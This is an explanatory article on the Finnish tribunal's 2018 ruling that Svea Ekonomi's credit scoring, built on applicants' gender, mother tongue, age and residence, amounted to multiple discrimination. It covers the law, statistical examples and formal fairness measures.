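# Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman and the Svea Ekonomi credit-scoring case

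## The refused purchase, the complaint and the law

In July 2015 the lender Svea Ekonomi refused a man credit for an online purchase because of his credit score, which drew on his gender, mother tongue, age and place of residence. A credit score ranks applicants by their estimated likelihood of failing to pay, and a lender can use it to accept or refuse them automatically. Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman took up the man's complaint. On 21 March 2018 the National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal found multiple discrimination, prohibited the practice and backed the prohibition with a conditional fine of EUR 100,000.

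In a statement published by Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, the Ombudsman described the ruling as the first legal decision on discrimination in automated credit granting. *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (Sargeant and Magnusson, 2024) uses the ruling as its worked example, partly because only a handful of judgments on algorithmic discrimination exist worldwide.

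### The refusal and the lender's explanations

According to AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*, the fullest account of the facts, the applicant was a Finnish-speaking man in his thirties from a sparsely populated rural area. He wanted to buy building materials from an online shop on credit. Neither Svea Ekonomi's own records nor the credit data file, a register where Finnish lenders can look up applicants' defaults, showed any payment default by him. The company did not check his income or wider finances, and its application procedure did not require that information from anyone.

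The type of credit helps explain that omission. It covers one purchase, up to its value, and the customer expects an answer at the checkout. Sargeant and Magnusson note that this makes detailed questions and background checks difficult or even impossible. But for a man with a clean record, it left the lender with very little information besides the score.

The company that refused him was the Finnish branch of a Swedish firm. In a description of its customer register, Svea Ekonomi (2017) gave its full name as Svea Ekonomi AB, Filial i Finland, and listed Pasi Väre, who later spoke for the company in public, as head of the branch. The parent company merged into Svea Bank on 3 January 2022, according to Finansinspektionen, the Swedish financial supervisor. Finansinspektionen describes a group that lends to businesses and private customers, handles invoices and operates in about ten countries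 besides Sweden.

When the man asked for reasons, Svea Ekonomi first replied that its decision required no justification. It then told him that the decision rested on a rating from a credit scoring service, which used statistical methods to combine data from various databases. The company explained that such services do not consider the individual applicant's creditworthiness, so their assessment may differ significantly from the applicant's own profile. It agreed that this might seem unfair to him. This candid explanation was awkward for the lender, because after the man took the matter to the Non-Discrimination Ombudsman, the central question became whether anyone had assessed him as an individual.

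### What each authority could do

The Ombudsman's office was then very new. It opened on 1 January 2015, the day the current Non-Discrimination Act came into force, and replaced the Ombudsman for Minorities. According to Equinet, the older office dealt only with ethnic discrimination, so it could hardly have taken up a Finnish-speaking man's complaint about his age and address. The new office covered discrimination on many grounds and had duties concerning foreign nationals, human trafficking and the removal of people from the country. The government appoints the Ombudsman, who works independently of it. Kirsi Pimiä held the post throughout the Svea Ekonomi case.

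The Ombudsman had a broad mandate but had to rely mostly on persuasion when dealing with private companies. Section 19 of the *Non-discrimination Act* (Ministry of Justice, Finland, 2014, English translation) allows the Ombudsman to help victims pursue complaints, issue general recommendations, try to reconcile the parties and give a reasoned opinion meant to stop or prevent unlawful conduct. The Ombudsman cannot prohibit conduct or impose fines.

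Those powers belong to the Tribunal. Under section 20(3), it can forbid a party to continue or repeat discrimination and attach a conditional fine, a sum set in advance that the party must pay only if it disobeys. It can also confirm a settlement between the parties, which then has the force of a judgment. The overview *Finnish Human Rights Structures* calls the Tribunal a "low threshold judicial body", meaning that it is easier to access than an ordinary court.

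Under section 21(2), a person who believes they have suffered discrimination may bring a case to the Tribunal. The Ombudsman or an organisation that promotes equality may also bring one, but only with that person's consent. The Ombudsman therefore could not have challenged Svea Ekonomi's scoring without an injured person who agreed to the case, however many customers the scoring affected. Pimiä evidently thought this too narrow. Her office's first report to Parliament listed discrimination without a victim among the points on which the Act needed development (Non-Discrimination Ombudsman, 2018).

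Neither authority could award the man money, though he could get a ruling on the lender's future conduct through the Tribunal. Sections 23 and 26 give a victim of discrimination a right to compensation from a provider of goods or services, but the victim has to claim it in a district court within two years of the discriminatory act. On the wording of section 26 alone, the time for a claim over the July 2015 refusal ran out in July 2017, about eight months before the Tribunal decided. According to the same report to Parliament, the risk of having to pay legal costs also weakens this remedy.

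Two other Finnish offices have names similar to the Non-Discrimination Ombudsman's. The Ombudsman for Equality supervises compliance with a separate law on equality between women and men. The Data Protection Ombudsman supervises the use of personal data and, in separate proceedings in 2019, ruled on Svea Ekonomi's handling of it.

### From complaint to decision

The Ombudsman investigated for more than a year and tried to reconcile the man and the company. When that failed, the office asked the Tribunal to rule, and announced the request in February 2017, about nineteen months after the refusal.

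At that point the case appeared to be about whether a lender may refuse credit because of where the applicant lives, which is how the Finnish news service MTV Uutiset reported it. The complainant said he had no default on record and could not get credit because people in his area were statistically more often unable to pay. According to the Ombudsman's press release, Svea Ekonomi admitted that it had not individually assessed his ability to pay, and the decision rested solely on a statistical estimate for his place of residence.

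Väre denied it. He told MTV Uutiset that the company always assessed ability to pay individually, that the statistical forecast was only one part of the process, and that poor communication with the customer might have caused the misunderstanding. This is hard to reconcile with what the company had written to the man. The two statements could both be true if "individual assessment" means only looking up a person's recorded defaults. For an applicant with no defaults, the decision would then depend on the statistics.

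The Ombudsman was concerned that the lender seemed to give more weight to the applicant's area than to the applicant's own means, and that a rule about residence could act as a hidden rule about ethnic origin wherever people of one origin live close together. Erik Sirén, who headed the insurance and financial advice service at FINE, a Finnish body that advises customers of banks and insurers, objected on consumer protection grounds. He said the law obliges a lender to assess whether a consumer can meet the terms before signing a contract, and that, going by the Ombudsman's description, nobody had done so. He added that he had never heard of such a procedure. But Väre said after the ruling that lenders used this type of scoring system very widely, and Pimiä also believed that other creditors relied on similar scoring with no individual assessment.

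By the time the Tribunal decided, the case had grown from one characteristic to four. In the wording that Equinet published, the Ombudsman asked the Tribunal to examine a refusal based on grounds "such as gender, age, language and their combined effect". Equinet's later summary, *Algorithms in credit scoring*, adds place of residence. The lender's defence probably explains much of the change in emphasis. Väre told MTV Uutiset after the decision that the customer had wrongly understood his address to have settled the matter. "We expressed the matter badly," he said (in Finnish), explaining that residence was one component of the scoring system. If residence was only one component, the natural next step was to look at the others, which were the man's gender, age and mother tongue. The correction made the address less important but weakened the lender's position, since the Act names both age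 and language as forbidden grounds.

The Tribunal's decision, number 216/2017, is dated 21 March 2018, according to *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices* (2019), a press notice on the European Data Protection Board's website. That was two years and eight months after the refusal. AlgorithmWatch dates the ruling to April 2018, most likely because the public learned of it then.

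### The Non-Discrimination Act as it stood

Section 8 of the Act forbids discrimination based on age, language, origin, nationality, religion, belief, opinion, political or trade union activity, family relationships, health, disability, sexual orientation and an open category of "other personal characteristics". The prohibition also applies when the discriminator acts on an assumption about the person or a fact about somebody else.

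Two of the four characteristics in the Svea Ekonomi score are missing from that list. One of them, place of residence, falls under the open category. The Finnish Constitution has a similar open-ended clause. *Comparative analysis in Romania, Finland and Italy of discrimination legislation* (Ignățoiu-Sora, Bello and colleagues, 2021) reports that Parliament's Constitutional Law Committee has named residence as one of the characteristics this clause may cover.

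Gender is more complicated, because section 3 leaves gender discrimination to the separate equality statute. A complaint about gender alone would have gone to the Ombudsman for Equality. According to the government's explanatory memorandum, however, the Non-Discrimination Act also covers discrimination on several grounds when gender is one of them. Ignățoiu-Sora and colleagues conclude that such cases fall entirely to the Non-Discrimination Ombudsman and the Tribunal. According to *Finnish Human Rights Structures*, the Ombudsman for Equality shares responsibility for some of these cases, but only the Non-Discrimination Ombudsman handles those in which the grounds interact. Under either account, the Non-Discrimination Ombudsman was the right office for the man's complaint.

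This situation is called multiple discrimination, which means discrimination based on more than one protected characteristic, including their combined effect. A protected characteristic is a personal attribute on which the law forbids less favourable treatment. The Act does not use the term "multiple discrimination". A working group proposed a specific provision on it, but the government left the provision out of its bill because it considered that the legislation already covered the matter implicitly.

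Scholars often draw finer distinctions. Ignățoiu-Sora and colleagues use three categories taken from the legal scholars Timo Makkonen and Sandra Fredman. "Multiple" discrimination in the narrow sense happens on different grounds at different times, as when a Roma woman meets ethnic prejudice in a shop and sexism when she applies for a job. In "compound" discrimination, several grounds add to one another on a single occasion. In "intersectional" discrimination, the grounds interact to produce something that neither would produce alone. The standard example is the forced sterilisation of Roma women, which neither Roma men nor other women underwent. In the Svea Ekonomi case, the Finnish authorities used "multiple discrimination" in its broad sense, for a single refusal on several grounds.

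The Act distinguishes two main forms of discrimination. Under section 10, discrimination is direct if someone, because of a personal characteristic, receives less favourable treatment than another person receives, has received or would receive in a comparable situation. The words "would receive" allow a comparison with a hypothetical person, such as the same applicant with one attribute changed. Under section 13, discrimination is indirect if a rule or practice looks neutral but leaves someone worse off than others because of a personal characteristic. The prohibition does not apply if the rule or practice has a legitimate aim and uses appropriate and necessary means to reach it. The Ombudsman's worry about addresses and ethnic origin concerned indirect discrimination.

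Section 11 of the Finnish Act allows different treatment openly based on a protected characteristic if it can be justified in one of two ways. Where the treatment has a basis in legislation, it must have an acceptable objective and the measures must be proportionate. Without specific legislation, the aim must be acceptable in terms of basic and human rights, and the means must again be proportionate. English law, as Sargeant and Magnusson stress, offers no defence of justification for direct discrimination.

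The second way of justifying different treatment is not available in certain fields, including the exercise of public authority, education, and access to an occupation. It is also unavailable in any field when the different treatment is based on ethnic origin. Consumer lending by a private company is not an excluded field, so a lender may in principle rely on the second way. But a lender whose criteria sort people by ethnic origin would have to find its justification in legislation.

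Section 28 divides the burden of proof. The party who brings the case must first present the facts on which the claim rests. If those facts, together with whatever else emerges in the proceedings, support a presumption of discrimination, the other side must prove that it did not break the prohibition. This matters in a dispute about a scoring system because an applicant sees only the refusal and whatever explanation the company chooses to give, while the company can find out what went into the score. Once the Ombudsman had shown enough to raise the presumption, Svea Ekonomi had to rebut it.

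## How the score turned population statistics into a refusal

Svea Ekonomi based its decision on its own customer records, the credit data file and the score. According to AlgorithmWatch, the records and the file showed no defaults, so the scoring system gave the applicant points for his place of residence, gender, age and mother tongue, and he did not get enough points to get credit.

The system used population data to calculate the percentage of people in each group with poor credit records. The higher that percentage, the fewer points a member of the group received. Men default more often than women, so they got fewer points. Finnish speakers got fewer points than Finland's Swedish speakers. Sargeant and Magnusson describe the same calculation, but they once list race among the variables where the other accounts list gender. This is probably a mistake, since they name gender a few lines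 later.

The man's own finances, which nobody had checked, played no part in this. Yet Svea Ekonomi's *Rekisteriseloste* (2017), a description of its customer register from two years later, states that the company could record a borrower's financial position. With the customer's consent, it also collected information from other lenders about earlier loans.

### Two changes that would have reversed the decision

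AlgorithmWatch reports that the man would have received the credit if he had been a woman, or if his mother tongue had been Swedish. Each comparison leaves everything else about him the same, including his clean record and his finances, which nobody had looked at.

The comparisons show that the refusal depended on the combination of his gender and language, on top of whatever points he had lost for his age and address. A Swedish-speaking man of his age from his area would have passed, and so would a Finnish-speaking woman.

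The system favoured people in more urban areas over him, but it is unclear from the record whether living in a city, or being a few years older, would have been enough to get him the credit.

### A worked example with invented numbers

The accounts of the case do not include the real points or pass mark, so this example uses invented ones. Suppose the lender adds up points for sex, language, age and area, and grants credit at 40 or more. A man gets 8 points and a woman 14. A Finnish speaker gets 8 and a Swedish speaker 13. The applicant's age and area are worth 10 points each.

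| Applicant | Gender | Mother tongue | Age | Area | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish-speaking man | 8 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 36 | Refusal |
| Finnish-speaking woman | 14 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 42 | Credit |
| Swedish-speaking man | 8 | 13 | 10 | 10 | 41 | Credit |

The Finnish-speaking man is four points short. Being a woman would add six points and speaking Swedish would add five, so either change would be enough. A characteristic can also lower his score without deciding the outcome by itself. If a city address were worth 13 points instead of 10, he would have 39 points and the lender would still refuse him.

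His salary could not change any of these totals, because the score does not include income. He would still score 36 if he earned twice as much, and the woman would still score 42 if she had lost her job the week before. The score also leaves out savings and any debts that the applicant is repaying on time.

### A group's default rate and one person's ability to pay

Payment default rates differ by sex and age. Asiakastieto, a Finnish credit information company, was one of the sources for Svea Ekonomi's customer register. Its payment default statistics, *Maksuhäiriötilastot Q1-Q4-2017*, report that 15.4% of men aged 30 to 34 had a payment default at the end of 2017, compared with 10.3% of women of that age. Among people aged 35 to 39, the figures were 15.3% and 9.7%. The difference by age was even larger, as only 5.6% of men aged 65 to 69 had a default. These figures are from more than two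 years after the refusal, and nothing shows that the scoring system used this series. But they suggest how a score built on such statistics would count against a man in his thirties.

The share of men with a past default was a poor measure of this man's risk. About 85 in 100 men in their early thirties had no default, and the lender had already checked that he had none. It still needed to know how likely a man with a clean record was to fall behind on this purchase. That likelihood is different from the share of all men who have a bad record, and probably much lower. None of the descriptions of the scoring system mentions an adjustment for this.

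Sargeant and Magnusson express the problem as estimation error. If p is the true probability that an applicant will default, given everything relevant about that person, and p̂ is the model's estimate, the error for that applicant is p̂ − p. Because the model uses only gender, language, age and area, p̂ is the same for everyone who shares those four characteristics, while p varies with their incomes and debts.

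Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half the men in a group have steady incomes and a 5% risk of default, while the other half have heavy debts and a 25% risk. A score based only on group membership gives all of them 15%. That is the correct average for the group, but it is ten percentage points too high for the men with steady incomes and ten too low for the men with heavy debts.

An assessment based on income would still need statistics. Andreeva and Matuszyk (2019), in *The law of equal opportunities or unintended consequences?*, point out that nobody can estimate a probability from one observation of one person. A lender who looks at an applicant's salary and debts also relies on how other people with similar salaries and debts have repaid. But salary and debts bear directly on whether the applicant can afford the payments, whereas his mother tongue is at most a rough stand-in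 for facts the lender has not collected.

### What happens when a lender removes gender

An obvious remedy would be to delete gender from the score. Andreeva and Matuszyk tested this on nearly 80,000 car loans that a major bank in an EU country issued between 2003 and 2009. Just over a quarter of the customers were women. They counted customers as bad if they missed two monthly payments in a row, as 1.30% of the women and 1.82% of the men did.

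The researchers first built a logistic regression model with gender and eleven other variables, including income, marital status, time in employment and the size of the down payment. Logistic regression gives each variable a weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability, in this case the probability of default. With the other variables held equal, a woman's odds of default were about 37% lower than a man's. The researchers then estimated the model again without gender.

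Leaving out gender hardly changed the model's accuracy. The researchers measured accuracy as the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen bad customer as riskier than a randomly chosen good one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On loans they had held back for testing, it was 0.890 both with and without gender.

But removing gender from the model changed who got credit. The researchers simulated lending decisions only for unmarried applicants, because in married couples the husband often applies on behalf of both. At a cut-off that rejected 60% of applicants overall, the model with gender rejected 45% of the women and 71% of the men. The model without gender rejected 54% of the women and 65% of the men. Removing gender therefore helped men and hurt women, but men were still rejected more often.

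Accuracy held up because other variables acted as proxies, carrying some of the same information as gender. In this data, marital status, occupation and net income were all directly correlated with gender. When the researchers removed the correlated variables as well, accuracy fell significantly. They argue that the legal ban on using gender can hurt women when women are the better risks, because it stops them from signalling this to the lender. That is a fair objection to the ban, although it rests on old car-loan data from one bank, and the researchers warn that women may not be the better risks for every kind of credit.

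The finding applies only partly to Svea Ekonomi. The bank's model had plenty of other information, including income, to make up for the loss of gender, but the Svea Ekonomi score had only three other known variables. In the invented example, the Finnish-speaking man and woman would both score 28 without the gender entry, so the lender would have to accept both or refuse both, wherever it put the new pass mark. The Swedish speaker would still score five points more than them, and the score would still not include anyone's salary.

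In later work, Sargeant and Magnusson draw on other technical studies to conclude that removing protected characteristics may reduce accuracy and does not remove the risk of disparities between groups.

Some scoring firms still defend the use of gender. Estonia's equality commissioner examined one of them in *Soo kui demograafilise tunnuse kasutamise lubatavus krediidiriski hindamisel* (2026), an opinion on whether credit-risk assessment may use gender. The firm uses logistic regression, and some of its models include age and gender. A person who had worked on such a model told the commissioner that women received higher scores. The firm replied that it used only variables with a statistically significant link to default, and that gender and age helped reduce errors in both directions.

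The car loan study gives reason to doubt that defence, because gender was highly significant there too but added almost nothing to accuracy. The opinion gives no accuracy figures for the Estonian models with and without gender, so it is hard to tell whether gender improved their accuracy. The commissioner rejected the practice on legal grounds and asked lenders to stop using gender.

### Who built the score, and whether it used machine learning

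The sources disagree about where the scoring system came from. AlgorithmWatch attributes the score to an external service provider, while Sargeant and Magnusson call it the company's internal scoring system. Svea Ekonomi's letter to the man supports AlgorithmWatch's account, since it referred to a credit scoring service. The company's 2017 register description lists two credit information companies, Suomen Asiakastieto and Bisnode Finland, and the national population information system as data sources, but it does not identify who calculated the score.

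Both versions could be partly true if Svea Ekonomi bought the score and built it into its own automated procedure. The Estonian firm described a similar division of labour, in which it supplies a score and the lender decides. The commissioner replied that such a score still affects people's access to credit in practice. The origin of the score also made little difference to the Finnish applicant, because Svea Ekonomi chose to rely on it.

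These accounts describe a system that converted the percentage of bad records in each group into points, which somebody could do with a table of statistics and a calculator. Nothing in them shows that it used machine learning, in which a computer derives a model from past data. Sargeant and Magnusson may give the impression that it did, because they analyse the case with a framework they designed for machine learning. Pimiä mentioned artificial intelligence in the statement that Equinet published, but only in a general remark that it and statistical mathematics often offer quick and inexpensive solutions. The lender itself had given economic reasons for its procedure.

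### The company's account

After the ruling, Väre still maintained that the score was only one part of an individual assessment. He told MTV Uutiset that granting credit always involves an overall assessment, including in this case. He also insisted that the company must be able to decide whom it lends to and that no outside body can set the criteria.

The search for defaults is the only part of that assessment on record that concerned the applicant individually. A single factor can decide an overall assessment when the case is close, so the two comparisons alone do not refute Väre. But he did not name anything else the company had weighed, and it had not asked about obvious factors such as income and debts.

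A separate complaint to the Data Protection Ombudsman adds to the doubt. According to the 2019 notice on the EDPB website, the company's explanation in that case showed that its automatic processing had not considered the applicant's financial position. The complaint concerned an upper age limit, however, so it cannot prove what happened to a man in his thirties in July 2015.

Svea Ekonomi was somewhat more open with customers after the ruling. In its June privacy notice, *Tietosuojaseloste* (2018), the company explained that it might use automated decisions and profiling to help calculate creditworthiness. It listed age, payment history and other loans among the factors it considered, and offered fully manual processing to any customer who asked. It is unclear whether the man could have asked for that in 2015.

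## Why the Tribunal found multiple discrimination

The Ombudsman could show less favourable treatment by changing one entry in the man's score. Besides the comparisons with a woman and a Swedish speaker, Sargeant and Magnusson report a comparison by age in their account of the decision. The man was in the 31–40 age band and would have passed if he had been at least 51. Each comparison uses a hypothetical person, which section 10 of the Act allows.

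The characteristic must also be the reason for the treatment. Haipola (2019), in *Regulating the Black Box*, a law thesis from the University of Turku, points out that this link can be hard to prove when people cannot follow the logic of a machine learning model. The link was easy to prove for Svea Ekonomi's points system because the characteristics were its inputs. The lender still had to justify the treatment.

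### Direct discrimination with a defence

The Tribunal classed the discrimination as direct because the lender openly sorted applicants by protected characteristics. A neutral-looking rule, such as a minimum income that fewer women than men could meet, would raise the question of indirect discrimination. The Tribunal treated place of residence, which might also seem neutral, as one of the "other personal characteristics" in section 8, so points for an address also counted as direct discrimination.

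According to *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024), direct discrimination generally cannot be objectively justified under EU law. Section 11 of the Finnish Act nevertheless gave Svea Ekonomi a defence. Finland can allow this because the EU directives on consumer services do not cover every characteristic. According to Haipola, a proposal to extend them to age, religion, disability and sexual orientation was still stalled in the Council in 2019, after eleven years. The Finnish legislature had meanwhile applied the same remedies to all the grounds in its own Act.

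The discrimination was "multiple" because the company assumed that the man was less creditworthy because of his gender, first language, age and place of residence. It awarded points based on each characteristic separately, so the disadvantages seem to have added up. Scholars who distinguish between types of multiple discrimination call this compound discrimination.

### How the lender's defence failed

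Svea Ekonomi relied on the part of section 11 that covers different treatment based on legislation. The argument had a foundation, because Finnish law requires lenders to check creditworthiness. Haipola traces this duty to chapter 7, section 14 of the Consumer Protection Act, which implements a 2008 EU directive on consumer credit.

The Tribunal accepted Svea Ekonomi's aim, agreeing that granting credit is a business, "the purpose of which is to gain profit", and that investigating creditworthiness has a basis in law. But the statutory duty that Svea Ekonomi invoked counted against it. The Consumer Protection Act requires lenders to use sufficient information about the consumer's income and other financial circumstances. The Tribunal held that the individual assessment required by law means an assessment of the person's own credit behaviour, credit history, income and assets. A lender that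 relies solely on a model of other people's behaviour does not carry out that assessment.

According to Sargeant and Magnusson, the Tribunal also named data that the company could have considered:

- income and expenditure
- debts and assets
- liabilities from securities and guarantees
- employment, including whether the contract was permanent or temporary

An applicant could enter most of this in an online form, although checking the answers would take the lender longer.

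The company's defence failed on proportionality. In the central passage, which Haipola quotes, the Tribunal found that the company had ignored information about the man's credit behaviour and financial standing that would have supported granting him credit, and had instead used "formal and abstract statistical payment default information" drawn from the behaviour of others. The Tribunal called this disproportionate and therefore unacceptable under section 11.

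The Tribunal's objection thus rested partly on this man's own circumstances. The lender gave no weight to facts in his favour or never asked for them. An applicant with poor finances would have had a weaker case on this point, even if the same score had led to the refusal.

### Gender and the Test-Achats judgment

On gender, the Tribunal referred to *Test-Achats*, a 2011 judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union about insurance. An EU directive on equal treatment in goods and services prohibited sex-based differences in individuals' premiums and benefits, but allowed member states to make an exception where sex was a determining factor in the risk and accurate statistics supported the difference. Test-Achats, a Belgian consumer association, and two individuals challenged the Belgian law that used this exception, and the Court declared the exception invalid from 21 December 2012.

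Under the judgment, an accurate average for one sex does not justify charging an individual member of that sex a different premium. Insurers had charged women differently because women live longer on average, and the Court did not have to find that men and women present equal risks to reach its conclusion.

The Tribunal inferred from this a general ban on using gender as an actuarial factor in financial services. Extending the rule from insurance premiums to loan refusals needs some support, which Haipola finds in the same directive's guarantee of equal access to goods and services regardless of gender. A bank that offered men and women different loan terms only because of their gender would breach the directive, so it would be odd if the bank could refuse a man a loan altogether for the same reason.

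American courts have been more willing to accept this kind of statistic. Haipola contrasts *Test-Achats* with *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Supreme Court of Wisconsin allowed judges to consider a risk score for reoffending that took gender into account. The court relied on the fact that men reoffend more often on average. But the comparison is loose, because Loomis made a due process claim, not an equal protection claim.

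The Tribunal could examine gender, despite the separate Equality Act, because the complaint concerned gender in combination with other grounds. It also supervises both the Equality Act and the Non-Discrimination Act, as the Human Rights Centre's *Finnish human rights structures regarding non-discrimination and equality* explains. According to the EDPB notice, the Tribunal prohibited a procedure that violated both Acts. This suggests that it found the use of gender unlawful under the Equality Act too, and did not treat gender only as one part of the combination. Being able to use the Non-Discrimination Act helped the man, because victims cannot take a case to the Tribunal themselves under the Equality Act.

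### Language and ethnic origin

The score gave the fewest points to people whose first language was neither Swedish nor Finnish. The Ombudsman argued in the petition that this would in practice separate applicants by ethnicity. Haipola adds a commercial objection that the lender might turn away a well-paid foreigner merely because of their native language.

EU case law gives the Ombudsman's argument some support. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020), in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, cite the *CHEZ* judgment for a definition of ethnicity that includes common language, nationality, religious faith and cultural background. But in *Jyske Finans*, which they also discuss, the claimant would have had to show that nationality was a reliable proxy for ethnicity. By analogy, a lender could demand proof that first language is a reliable proxy too.

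A finding that the score discriminated by ethnic origin could have mattered because a lender can justify such treatment only if it has a basis in legislation. But Svea Ekonomi had already argued that its treatment had such a basis, so the restriction would only have removed a fallback. The Tribunal then rejected the defence as disproportionate, so it did not need to decide the question of ethnic origin. The complainant would also have been a poor test case because he belonged to the Finnish-speaking majority.

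### Residence and age

The scoring method divided residential areas into a grid. Sargeant and Magnusson report that the man received the lowest score for residence because his sparsely populated area had not produced any statistically significant information. Early press coverage had instead reported that his neighbours' poor payment record counted against him.

According to AlgorithmWatch, the Tribunal also held that nobody's ability to repay can be deduced from their place of residence, even with statistical methods. That is plainly right about any one person, but too strong as a general statement about statistics. Incomes differ between areas, so an address in a well-populated area may give some information about ability to repay, although the lender had not shown that this man's address did.

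The Tribunal was more open to the use of age than to that of the other variables. It acknowledged that age may be relevant to creditworthiness, mainly for young people, but found no justification for counting it against an applicant of this man's age. Young adults have had little time to build up a payment record, which may be why the Tribunal made the distinction. Equinet quotes Pimiä as listing "young age" among the grounds in the case, but the applicant was in his thirties, which was evidently not young enough to justify the lender's use of age. British law gives lenders more freedom to consider age. Sargeant and Magnusson cite an official memorandum according to which financial firms may use age to price risk, including the risk that a borrower will not repay.

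### The argument from cost

The lender's best argument was that group statistics predict losses at almost no cost. A manual check on a small purchase could cost more than the lender expects to earn from it.

Statistics about other people can also help applicants. Haipola cites the Article 29 Working Party, a former EU body of national data protection authorities, which gave the hypothetical example of a card company cutting a customer's limit because of the behaviour of other people in the same area who used the same shops. The Working Party objected that people could lose opportunities because of what others did, but added that the same kind of data might help people without a conventional credit history get credit.

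The Tribunal accepted the company's pursuit of profit, but held that this did not entitle it to disregard facts about the applicant. This reply holds even if group statistics have predictive value. Pimiä answered publicly that creditors should not use quick and inexpensive methods to discriminate. That answer is incomplete on its own, because under section 11, whether the lender discriminated depends partly on whether its reasons are good enough.

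The Ombudsman's petition gave a more practical reply, suggesting that the lender would need to investigate an applicant's finances only when the automatic score was too low. The lender would then keep most of its savings, since it could still accept everyone else without a manual check.

Haipola objects that this would create a new inequality, as the invented scores in the previous section show. The Finnish-speaking woman with 42 points would get credit automatically, even if she had just lost her job, while the man with 36 would have to prove his income. Language groups with low scores would face scrutiny that others avoided. The suggestion is also hard to reconcile with the Consumer Protection Act, which requires sufficient financial information about the consumer whatever their score. It would probably have given this man his loan, but how the lender treated him would still have depended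 on his gender and language.

The cost argument has weakened since 2015. FIN-FSA, Finland's financial supervisor, reports in *Supervision release 8 April 2026* (2026) that all the credit institutions it reviewed now use the Positive Credit Register, which gives them data on consumers' incomes and existing loans.

### Are the variables banned?

On the narrower of two possible readings, the ruling bars a lender from refusing credit solely because of a score built from these characteristics. The Tribunal's wording supports this, since it objected to an assessment "solely based on such models". AlgorithmWatch reads the decision similarly. Under this reading, a lender that has no individual credit history for an applicant may still calculate a score, but may not base its decision on that score alone.

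The Ombudsman's office took a somewhat stricter view. According to AlgorithmWatch, the office holds that statistical data must not weigh more than individual factors. A lender that considered both the score and an applicant's income, for example, could therefore still break the rule by giving the statistical data more weight.

On the wider reading, lenders may not use these variables at all. This is most convincing for gender, because the *Test-Achats* principle applies regardless of how much weight a company gives to sex. FIN-FSA later took a similar view when it described gender and native language as discriminatory factors that some lenders used in assessing credit risk, and it did not limit the criticism to lenders that used no other factors. For age, however, a complete ban would contradict the Tribunal's remark about young applicants.

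Under the ruling, lenders therefore effectively cannot use gender, but they can sometimes use age. They would have to justify using language or residence, and the Tribunal's remarks suggest that a justification for using residence is unlikely to succeed.

Adding income to the model would not be enough to make it lawful. If a lender weighs salary, debts and first language, and language decides a close case, the applicant has still been treated less favourably because of language, since section 10 does not require the characteristic to be the only cause. The lender would still have to show that using language was proportionate, though it would have a better argument than Svea Ekonomi had.

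### A formal reading of the ruling

Sargeant and Magnusson translate the Tribunal's reasoning into statistics. They divide the information about an applicant into protected characteristics, x_p, and legitimate features, x_l, such as income and debts. The model's estimate of the probability of default, y, is p̂(y|x). Conditional statistical parity holds if

E[p̂(y|x) | x_l, x_p] = E[p̂(y|x) | x_l].

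E stands for an average. The equation means that applicants with the same legitimate features have the same average predicted risk, whatever their protected characteristics. Two people with equal incomes and debts should not receive different estimates because one is a man.

Svea Ekonomi's score fails this test almost by construction. Sargeant and Magnusson describe it as "more or less" p̂(y|x_p), a prediction from protected characteristics alone. If men are scored as riskier than women, this happens at every income level.

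They regard this kind of parity as an incomplete legal test, however, because real risks may differ between groups. Their alternative uses the estimation error from the previous section, written here as ε. Conditional estimation parity requires

E[ε | x_p, x_l] = E[ε | x_l].

In other words, among applicants with the same legitimate features, the model should not overestimate one group's risk more than another's. The size of any departure is

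ω = |E[ε | x_l, x_p] − E[ε | x_l]|.

If the groups have equal true risks once the legitimate features are held constant, the true probabilities cancel out of this expression, leaving only the gap in the model's predictions. The two kinds of parity are then equivalent, but they are not when the true risks differ.

The difference can be seen in an invented example where a model estimates a 15% risk for men and a 10% risk for an equal number of women with identical incomes and debts.

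| Group | Model's estimate | Equal true risks | Error | Unequal true risks | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 15% | 8% | +7 points | 15% | 0 |
| Women | 10% | 8% | +2 points | 10% | 0 |

With equal true risks, the average error is 4.5 points. Each group's error is 2.5 points from that average, and its estimate is also 2.5 points from the average estimate of 12.5%. With unequal true risks, the model makes no error for either group, so it satisfies estimation parity while giving men a worse rating than women.

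A lender using the model in the second case would still be treating men less favourably because of their gender. Sargeant and Magnusson stress that the ban on direct discrimination applies even where the difference in risk is real. Estimation parity alone therefore cannot show that a lender has complied with the law.

Their account of the Svea Ekonomi case nevertheless blurs this distinction. They conclude from the Tribunal's rejection of age and gender that these variables did not improve accuracy in a way that reflected the true process behind defaults. This does not follow, because the Tribunal rejected gender on the ground that the law prohibits its use, and a legal prohibition is not evidence that men and women repay equally well. The evidence they cite from the Ombudsman concerns how each characteristic changed the man's score, not how often comparable people defaulted. They also mistakenly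 list race as an input, where the case concerned gender, and this matters because different legal rules apply to race.

In Andreeva and Matuszyk's car loan study, women were less likely to default even with income and other variables held equal, which is a further reason for caution. Sargeant and Magnusson partly answer this by calling a variable non-legitimate if it would not improve predictions once the modeller had all the features that truly determine default. No bank has all of those features. Gender might not improve predictions in a model that did, but nobody tested that in the Finnish case, and the Tribunal did not need to know it to reach its decision.

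Sargeant and Magnusson's criticism of the lender's missing information is stronger. Some uncertainty about repayment is unavoidable, because a borrower with excellent finances may fall ill or lose a job. But they hold the modeller responsible for uncertainty that exists only because the lender has not collected relevant facts. Svea Ekonomi could have reduced this uncertainty by asking about income and debts. Their reading also fits the case well on place of residence, since the company gave the man its lowest score for his area even though its own data showed nothing significant about it.

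## The conditional fine, compliance and later rules for lenders

The Tribunal prohibited Svea Ekonomi from repeating the discrimination and, as MTV Uutiset reported, gave it six months from receiving the decision to comply. The fine of EUR 100,000 was conditional, so the company would have to pay only if it failed to change its scoring in time or later went back on the change.

### How the fine worked

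The Ombudsman had left the sum to the Tribunal, asking only that it be "sufficiently effective, proportionate and cautionary". According to Equinet, the Tribunal's figure also reflected the seriousness of the discrimination. Still, the company paid nothing for refusing this man or anyone else it had already rejected because of their score.

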